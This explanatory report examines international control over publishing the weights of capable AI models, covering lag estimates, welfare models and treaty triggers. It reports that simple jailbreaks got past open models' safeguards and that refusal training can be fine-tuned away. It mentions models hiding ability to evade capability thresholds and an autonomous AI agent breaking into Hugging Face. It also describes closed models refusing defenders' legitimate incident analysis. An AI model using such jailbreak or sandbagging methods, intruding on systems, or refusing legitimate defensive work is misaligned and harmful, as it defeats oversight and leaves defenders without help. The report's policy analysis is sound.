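# International authority over the release of highly capable AI model weights

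## Why a release in one country affects every other

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, which takes huge amounts of computing. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep their models closed, which means they store the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download from the internet.

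Release authority is the power to permit, delay or forbid the publication of a model's weights. As of December 2026, developers hold it, subject to any applicable national law. Several proposals would move some or all of this authority to the international level for the most capable models, because weights published in one country are available almost immediately in all the others.

### What publication allows

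Few models described as open come with their training data and code, which let others study or rebuild them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models that do. *The state of open source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, which advocates openness, reports that none of sixteen notable releases includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. This hardly matters for the question of release, since the weights alone are enough to use and change a model.

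Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offers the strongest open-weight model of late 2026 on a public download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and two typed commands can install one popular program and start the model with it. A model that size needs a lot of specialised hardware, so the typical user is an organisation or someone who rents machines. But someone with a copy can pass it on, run it where nobody else sees the questions or answers, and train it further on new material (fine-tuning).

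Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the training and filters that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of several government bodies, known as AI safety institutes, that test advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filtering and banning abusive users all require control over access to the model, so a developer cannot impose them on people who hold their own copies. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, is built into the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

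Testers have seldom needed to go that far. AISI's staff got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by asking again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got through the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so the comparison calls for some caution. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an official joint test with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found something similar: the safeguards of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

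A developer who discovers a problem like this in a closed model can update the filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains. The developer loses all of these options once users have downloaded the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as having "no undo button". A licence can forbid some uses, but enforcement is weak. The paper cites allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited it.

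Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that the model could attack six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with some 200 million users, using about $1,000 of computing. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet shipped to users, and built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded. Neither Zhipu nor a Chinese regulator could now take the model away from an attacker in another country.

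### Which models lead, and how far they trail

The most capable models, known as the frontier, are closed. Lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in a downloadable, or open-weight, one. Testers measure it by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the time between the two.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score, 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days before the measurement, with 323 points and a lag of 177 days. Other open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, France's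 Mistral Large 4, and models from Meta and Nvidia, scored lower. Amazon (2026) compared most of these models when it launched Ergo. Kimi beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in that comparison, while Ergo wins on all three of Amazon's private ones. The results could mean that Amazon's tests favor its own model or that public tests overstate Kimi's abilities.

The most careful public estimate for cyber capabilities, from AISI in July 2026, is that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also ran longer exercises on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in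 these as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Other groups have used different measures. CAISI, the American institute, ran a mixed suite of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a composite index of general capability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a cyber version of it. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pools 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

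| Source | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, mixed benchmarks | about 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | average since January 2026 | general capability index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | after August 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
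| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | general capability index | 93 days (best US model: 177) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | undated | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private |

Much of the spread in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model, which appeared in October, scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, which looks like a very small gap. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi beats every closed model on one coding benchmark but scores 35.7 on a set of scientific computing tasks, against 70.2 for Claude Fable 5.2. All the estimates also count from the day a closed model became available, and Raschka points out that the laboratories may have had equally strong models privately before then. Someone drafting a rule could reasonably plan on a lag of three to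 eight months.

The lag may also change. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate of the lag whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. As of July they had not. On a benchmark of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. By late September Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong capabilities for building complete attacks on its own. Barry's figure for the lag is a little more reassuring. If it is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches closed models from about January or February, before the April jumps.

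### Benefits and risks

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, can adapt the model to its own work, and keeps a fixed version that no supplier can change or withdraw. AISI counts these as real benefits and adds that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language too small to interest commercial suppliers, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Developers also benefit, because published weights let other companies host a model and spread it further, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI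 strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity. The total benefit is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect and had to reason from older work on open-source software.

Privacy, low cost and freedom to modify are just as useful to attackers. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations rather than to a well-run bank. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, but an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. Biology is the other main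 worry. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below their best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to Zhang, they concluded that the release could add new dangerous capability, although two Chinese open-weight models already did about as well. Users can also cause harm unintentionally. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

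### Who decides today

Three companies faced a similar choice in 2026, and each decided alone. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards. Moonshot took a middle course with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without those cuts. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts reduced the improvement over that model by about a sixth.

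Many large developers have written policies that commit them to extra precautions once a model reaches a measured level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. These policies are voluntary, and Zhang doubts that they would hold under pressure. Existing laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to document and publish how they manage risk. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

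The AI safety institutes can test models and warn about them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes examined the model in the interval and published their findings on 23 July, including the one about its safeguards. Moonshot released the weights that month anyway, and neither institute had the power to stop it. No international body has that power either. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI in a declaration that did not deal separately with the most advanced models, and the United States and Britain did not sign it.

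There are three kinds of proposals to change this. The first would create an international agency that examines each highly capable model before publication and approves or refuses its release. The second would set red lines by treaty. States would agree in advance that nobody may publish a model with certain dangerous abilities, and officials would have no discretion over individual cases. The third, mutual recognition, would leave the decision with national regulators, but each state would accept the others' tests and approvals, so a developer cleared in one member country would not have to repeat the process in another.

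## What one country gains by withholding alone

Governments find it hard to agree on security, so it matters how much one country can achieve by itself. A developer or government that withholds a model's weights delays others only until they find a model of similar ability elsewhere. Whether the delay protects anyone depends on who finds a substitute first and how quickly defenders can act.

### A worked example

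The numbers in this example are invented. A developer in country A builds a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withholds the weights for twelve months. After five months, a developer in country B publishes a model that is just as good. Defenders, the people who maintain software and protect networks, get private access to A's model on the first day. They need three months to find and patch the flaws the model can exploit.

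If A had published at once, attackers would have had three months to use the model against unpatched systems. When A withholds alone, attackers have to wait for B's release in month five, two months after defenders finish patching. The last seven months of A's restriction delay no attacker, because anyone can download B's model. If B also agreed to withhold for twelve months, attackers would wait seven months longer, but the agreement would protect no additional systems, because defenders finish patching by month three either way.

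The answer reverses if defenders need eight months to patch the flaws, as they might if the flaws are in hospital equipment or power stations. A's withholding alone then leaves three months between B's release and the last patch, and only joint withholding closes that gap. As long as defenders have early access, an agreement with B reduces exposure only if patching takes longer than B takes to publish a substitute.

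Early access matters as much as timing. The table shows how many months attackers have the capability before defenders finish patching.

| Situation | A publishes at once | A withholds alone | A and B both withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, 3 months to patch | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Early access for defenders, 8 months to patch | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| No early access, 3 months to patch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
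| No early access, 3 months to patch, attackers steal the model in month 2 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

Without early access, defenders start work on the same day as attackers, and withholding only postpones the three dangerous months. If attackers also steal the model in month two, withholding mainly delays defenders. Defenders are then exposed for six months if A withholds alone, because they can start work with B's model in month five, and for thirteen months if A and B both withhold. A treaty that only forbade publication could therefore leave defenders worse off than no treaty.

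### Commey's welfare model

The example fixes every date in advance and counts only unpatched months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the dates as random and weighs delay against the other harms and benefits of release. His model has three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a closed model's answers (distillation), buy access through intermediaries or wait for a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries have few of these options and mostly use whatever is public. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations.

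The developer chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, through a hosted service or for approved users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does
- open weights with default safeguards
- open weights with minimal restrictions

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries (S) and defenders (D) each obtain an adequate substitute at a random time. The average wait in years is one divided by the annual rate, λ_S or λ_D. In Commey's baseline, λ_S is 0.95, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average, and λ_D is 0.70, so defenders wait about 1.43 years. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. For instance, Kimi K3 might have replaced a closed model for simpler attacks but not for the hardest exploits.

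Access on either side changes the capability gap between attackers and defenders:

$$\Delta_r(t)=\Delta_0+q_S X_S(t)-(q_D+\eta n_r)X_D(t)$$

Here r is the chosen policy and Δ₀ is the initial gap. Each X is 0 before a group has access and 1 afterwards. q_S and q_D measure how much the model directly helps each side. Defensive reach, n_r, is how widely the policy spreads the model among defenders. The factor η is the extra protection from having many independent defenders work on different software. Default safeguards reduce the defenders' term a little because they sometimes block legitimate work.

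Harm, H, grows faster than the gap does, and includes a separate amount for opportunistic misuse. The welfare produced by a policy is then

$$W(r)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,[\,b_r(t)-H_r(t)\,]\,dt-I_r$$

where b_r covers everyday benefits such as privacy, local control and competition, and ρ discounts the future. The last term, I_r, is a one-time charge for irreversibility. Commey sets it at zero for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones.

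If a model is withheld, sophisticated adversaries get more discounted time with the capability than defenders do exactly when they obtain substitutes at a higher rate (λ_S > λ_D). At the baseline rates, an adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to what defenders can do, because fewer of them already had the capability. The reverse is true when defenders obtain substitutes faster. In one of Commey's test cases, with rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders.

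Neither result is enough to decide whether to publish. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full capability from a release. In a simplified version of the model, there can be a threshold for λ_S, with controlled access better below it and open release better above it. If misuse or irreversible loss is severe enough, controlled access is better at every value of λ_S. Large everyday benefits can make open release better at every value.

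### What an agreement changes in the model

For a defender-first window of length τ, Commey derives the chance that a representative defender deploys protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

$$P=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

The new term, μ, is the speed of deployment. Treating the invented numbers from the worked example as averages gives μ = 4 a year (three months to patch) and λ_S = 2.4 a year (five months to a substitute). With a one-year window, defenders finish first only 62% of the time. The fixed dates made A's restraint look safer than it would be, because substitutes sometimes arrive early and patches late.

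Commey does not model an agreement between states, but foreign release is one of the routes that add up to λ_S. Suppose it accounts for 1.8 of the 2.4, and theft and the other routes for 0.6. If joint withholding removes the foreign route entirely, the defenders' chance of patching first rises from 62% to 86%. If patching takes eight months on average, the chance rises from 38% to 63%. An agreement therefore helps most where foreign release is the main route to a substitute, and much less where theft is. In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, adversaries need three months on average to get a substitute and defenders need two years to patch. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an endless one would do barely better.

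In the baseline run of Commey's full model, a defender-first window had the best welfare score, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights scored −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The best window was 1.72 years, but he warns against reading this as a recommendation because it lies close to the two-year maximum he imposed. He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights scored best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

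How often controlled access came out best depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access came out best in 38.2% of combinations when misuse was in the top quarter of its range and 2.5% when misuse was in the bottom quarter. The share fell from 25.3% when adversary substitution was in the slowest quarter of its range to 12.9% when it was in the fastest. These figures are shares of the combinations Commey chose to test, not probabilities. With narrower input ranges the share was 7.7%, and with wider ranges it was 32.3%.

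All the inputs are assumptions, as Commey says. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders take to get a usable substitute, and the lag estimates compare only release dates. The assumption that matters most for an international agreement is that the two groups find substitutes independently. But a foreign open-weight release reaches everyone on the same day, so it gives attackers a head start only if they can put the model to use sooner. This is possible with very large models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, more than a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer is likely to have.

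There is some evidence that restrictions hold defenders back. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Commey recounts that the response team tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The obstacle was a safeguard on hosted models, not withheld weights, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. But the defenders got past it only because a Chinese company had published a substitute. The programmer who blogs as antirez describes a more common problem, which is that open-source maintainers outside the access programmes miss flaws they could have found with better models.

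### Whether a short delay is enough

Some critics of international control accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and want to use the time before they do. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". Once somebody has achieved a given level of ability, reproducing it gets much cheaper. Within a couple of years, what took a world-class computing cluster often takes only a gaming chip in a laptop. A regime that tried to contain the ability permanently would have to watch a growing number of people and would become less effective over time. Toner wants to use the buffer to strengthen hospitals, power grids and disease monitoring instead. She supports limited delays that lengthen it, and better forecasts so that defenders can start before the model exists.

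In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add that control over releases tends to expand. If a first restriction gains only a few months, governments that want more time will have to license models and may end up controlling what researchers publish. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

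*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for a short delay by a single company. In its game, a laboratory decides how many weeks of exclusive access to a new model defenders get. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. When both sides received each new model at the same time, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 168 days.

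That result depends on attackers having no other source. In the game, they stay one model generation behind until the laboratory publishes, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work. In reality, Zhipu published GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview appeared, before a 168-day window would have ended, though testers disagree about whether the two models were equal. The margin also appears thin because repairs may take about as long as a foreign substitute takes to arrive. At the rates Landolt and colleagues assume, a defender using Mythos Preview takes about ten weeks on average to find one flaw and ship a patch, and the patch takes another nine weeks to reach all users, for a total of more than four months. These rates are rough because they come from a panel of AI models playing security experts.

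A short delay can therefore be enough for well-run software companies with early access. The case for a short delay is much weaker in biology. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defences would take years even in the best case. If defenders need three years and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, withholding alone leaves them exposed for 31 months and joint withholding for 24, so a one-year agreement would hardly help. Governments would need a much longer prohibition, or protections that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that kind of protection, which can start now.

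Another version of the argument is that restrictions can wait until a first disaster. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), expects governments to act quickly after a serious but limited attack, and thinks that campaigning for restrictions before then would waste political effort. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before a very large one. A ban passed after an attack also cannot recall the model that made the attack possible, or bind a developer in another country who is about to publish the next one.

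### Whether national law is enough

The country with the leading laboratories can hold back its own best models and make it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers cannot overtake American ones without American chips, and that distillation brings them within a few months of the American lead. If so, better enforcement of chip controls and action against distillation would lengthen the lag without a treaty. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain commercially from a longer lag, but the reasoning does not depend on that. If the lag grew to several years, national restraint would give most defenders the time they needed.

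So far, no country acting alone has come close to containing open-weight models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that DeepSeek built its R1 model under severe export restrictions, and that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips. He doubts that any one jurisdiction can contain these models. Where governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to move to foreign providers and informal channels that nobody monitors. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful, but only about controls aimed at the right chokepoints. Chip controls may slow the training of future models, but they cannot stop a developer from publishing a model it has already trained.

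National authority over release also has limits. The United States introduced a review of frontier models in 2026, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was voluntary and exempted American open-weight models. In October the government had not yet published the rules, and Conner could not establish which models they covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). American courts may limit a stricter system because it is unclear whether model weights count as protected speech, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026).

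Even a perfect domestic law would not bind developers in other countries. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, concluded that the risks would persist regardless of American policy if other capable countries did not restrict weights too. It also warned that investment and talent might move to more permissive countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns that penalising open models at home would hand leadership in them to other countries. The country that restricts weights bears these losses, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. This is a reason to expect countries acting alone to restrict less than they would if they decided together.

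### Whether release is the wrong target

Another objection is that the greatest dangers come from building frontier models, whether or not anyone publishes them. Anthropic mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, and it notes that such a model might well stay secret. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists other risks from unreleased models, including theft by outsiders and misuse by a laboratory's own staff. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's investigation found that one of its own research models, which it had been testing internally with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

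This objection is right about the limits of an authority over release. The authority would have no power over secret military models or accidents inside laboratories. Toner considers adapting to misuse a familiar kind of problem, but she is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. Governments worried about those dangers would need agreements on development and security as well. They would still have to deal with small groups that cannot build or steal a frontier model but can download one.

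Better security at the laboratories also makes withholding more useful. In Commey's model, theft is one of the routes in λ_S, and in the worked example theft turned a year of joint restraint into thirteen months of exposure. A government that asks others to withhold models should expect questions about its own companies' security.

People on both sides of the open-weight debate accept that some common rules may be necessary. In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), technology companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign and thinks open weights could just as easily favour attackers. But it opposes banning them, and proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It says the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons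 is possible because China would benefit too. Antirez does not think current open models are that dangerous, but writes that once models are, no company should be able to decide alone whether its own model is safe.

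## Treaty red lines and where to draw them

A red line is a treaty rule, agreed in advance, that nobody may publish the weights of a model with a forbidden ability, however useful publication might be.

### How a fixed prohibition works

A treaty rule against releasing model weights needs a test for which weights may not be published. Because treaties bind governments rather than companies, it must also require each member state to stop its own developers from publishing those weights, usually through a national law. Members also need a procedure for deciding whether one of them has broken the rule.

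In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed procedure for handling suspected breaches. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. Under Article XI of their draft treaty, a state that suspects a breach notifies the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members act themselves, which as a last resort can mean sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

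The draft borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. Even five days is slow for published weights, because copies will have spread by then. A finding can therefore punish a release and deter the next one but cannot reverse it. The council also acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

A fixed rule has some advantages. Developers know what they may publish before they pay for training, and a government cannot trade a favourable decision for something else it wants. States may also accept a rule more easily before they know whose release it will block. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an appeal with more than 300 prominent signatories, describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival governments can agree.

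The World Economic Forum (2025) thinks red lines work best when the forbidden behaviour is measurable and obviously unacceptable. It is hard to have both. Helping a terrorist start a pandemic is obviously unacceptable, but nobody can measure it directly. A model's score on a virology test is easy to measure, but reasonable people will disagree about whether 70% is unacceptable.

The main drawback of a red line is that a fixed rule leaves no way to weigh one consideration against another. In Commey's simulations, the best policy depended on how much misuse to expect and how quickly each side could find a substitute, and a red line accounts for neither. A red line also doesn't remove all discretion, because somebody has to choose the tests and update the numbers. In the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts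 thirty days, and extending it requires the approval of the council, where either power can veto it. A treaty that fixed its numbers in the main text would be much slower to adapt. For example, states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which dates from 1968.

### Four possible triggers

A drafter can choose among four main triggers. One is the increase in a user's ability to cause harm, usually called "uplift".

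| Trigger | What it measures | How a developer could evade it | How it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount of calculation in training | More efficient methods, or distillation | Needs lowering about threefold a year |
| Measured capability | Performance on set tasks | Hiding ability, or stopping just below the line | New tools and prompts make old models stronger |
| Uplift | What people can do with the model that they could not do without it | Choosing participants or comparison tools that shrink the difference | Changes as the comparison tools improve |
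| Lead over public models | Ability beyond what anyone can already download | Many small steps, or waiting for a foreign release | Resets with each release |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the easiest red line to check because an inspector can estimate it before training begins. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that the lowest thresholds in proposed treaties range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

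Compute is a poor guide to danger, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, half the European threshold of 10²⁵, yet the model nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on a test relevant to biological weapons. Compute thresholds also become outdated, because the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. To keep catching the same abilities, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1×10²⁴ after two years. The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974 does not have this problem, because the destructive power of a kiloton stays the same. AI progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

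Measured capability is closer to what governments care about, and using it as the red line rewards developers for making a model less dangerous. For example, Moonshot's cuts to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered the model's score on the company's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A red line at 85% would have allowed only the version with the cuts, while a compute threshold would probably have treated both versions alike.

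But the tests are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can change the results a lot, and that Britain's AISI has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that if a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, that is good evidence of safety, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

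The treaty has to specify who bears the burden of proof when test results are inconclusive. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests that would convince a sceptic. The OECD describes red lines on AI behaviour as requiring developers to show, with high confidence, that their systems will comply. Putting the burden on developers makes sense for open weights because a mistaken release is permanent, but with today's tests it could turn a narrow prohibition into a ban on most strong models.

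Open-weight models also need a different kind of test. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure the most a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, rather than how the model behaves on release day. The framework, produced jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu (known internationally as Z.AI), recommends that testers attack the model themselves, for instance by fine-tuning it for harmful work. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often only hide it, and researchers have undone some of the best with as few as ten unrelated training examples. Filtering the original training data, as Moonshot did, holds up much better, although an attacker can still give the model the missing documents.

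Uplift is the most direct measure of harm. Righetti suggests a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The trial would presumably use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, and a clear result would be hard to dismiss. But it would be slow. If it took six months, a foreign developer three to eight months behind might well publish a similar model before the results came in. Uplift trials are therefore more useful for setting a capability threshold than for judging each release.

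The last trigger compares a model with what is already available. Tse and colleagues reason that publishing another model adds little risk if people can get the same ability cheaply elsewhere. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b. But each release raises the baseline for the next one. If a treaty allowed any model that scored up to five points above the best public one, six releases could raise the public level by thirty points without breaching the treaty. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up, and recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend.

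The most workable treaty would probably use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, then a capability threshold to decide which ones the prohibition covers. Scholefield and colleagues also treat compute as a first filter. The treaty can allow exceptions based on a comparison with public models, provided it caps how far that baseline can rise.

### Release in tiers

A single line treats a model just above it very differently from one just below. Özcan and colleagues would reduce this difference with tiers that let developers release a model more openly the safer they show it to be. Most models could remain freely downloadable. Approved researchers could download the weights of a model that exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable to science, under security rules like those that UK Biobank applies to medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment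 where they use the model without holding the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or to selected users, and must suspend the release of red ones. The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can absorb the harm. Publishing a model's weights removes monitoring and widens the pool of possible attackers, so the framework sets a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

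This is useful guidance for a company, but applying it takes too much judgement for it to serve as a red line. The fourth consideration is especially awkward for a treaty. Tse and colleagues say that the same model can be acceptable in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one, but published weights reach both. Treaty members would have to set the line for their most vulnerable member or accept that some countries will bear more risk than others. Resilience also improves as defenders patch systems, which is a reason to let some prohibitions expire.

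The framework, which Zhipu helped to write, cites the company's GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release. Zhipu first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. That gave defenders some time to prepare. But the framework also says that once weights are public, a model's safety training is the only protection still working, so the remaining risk depends on how durable that training is. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards easily, which is a poor result by that standard.

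### A sample clause

The following clause combines these ideas for cyberattacks. All the numbers are invented.

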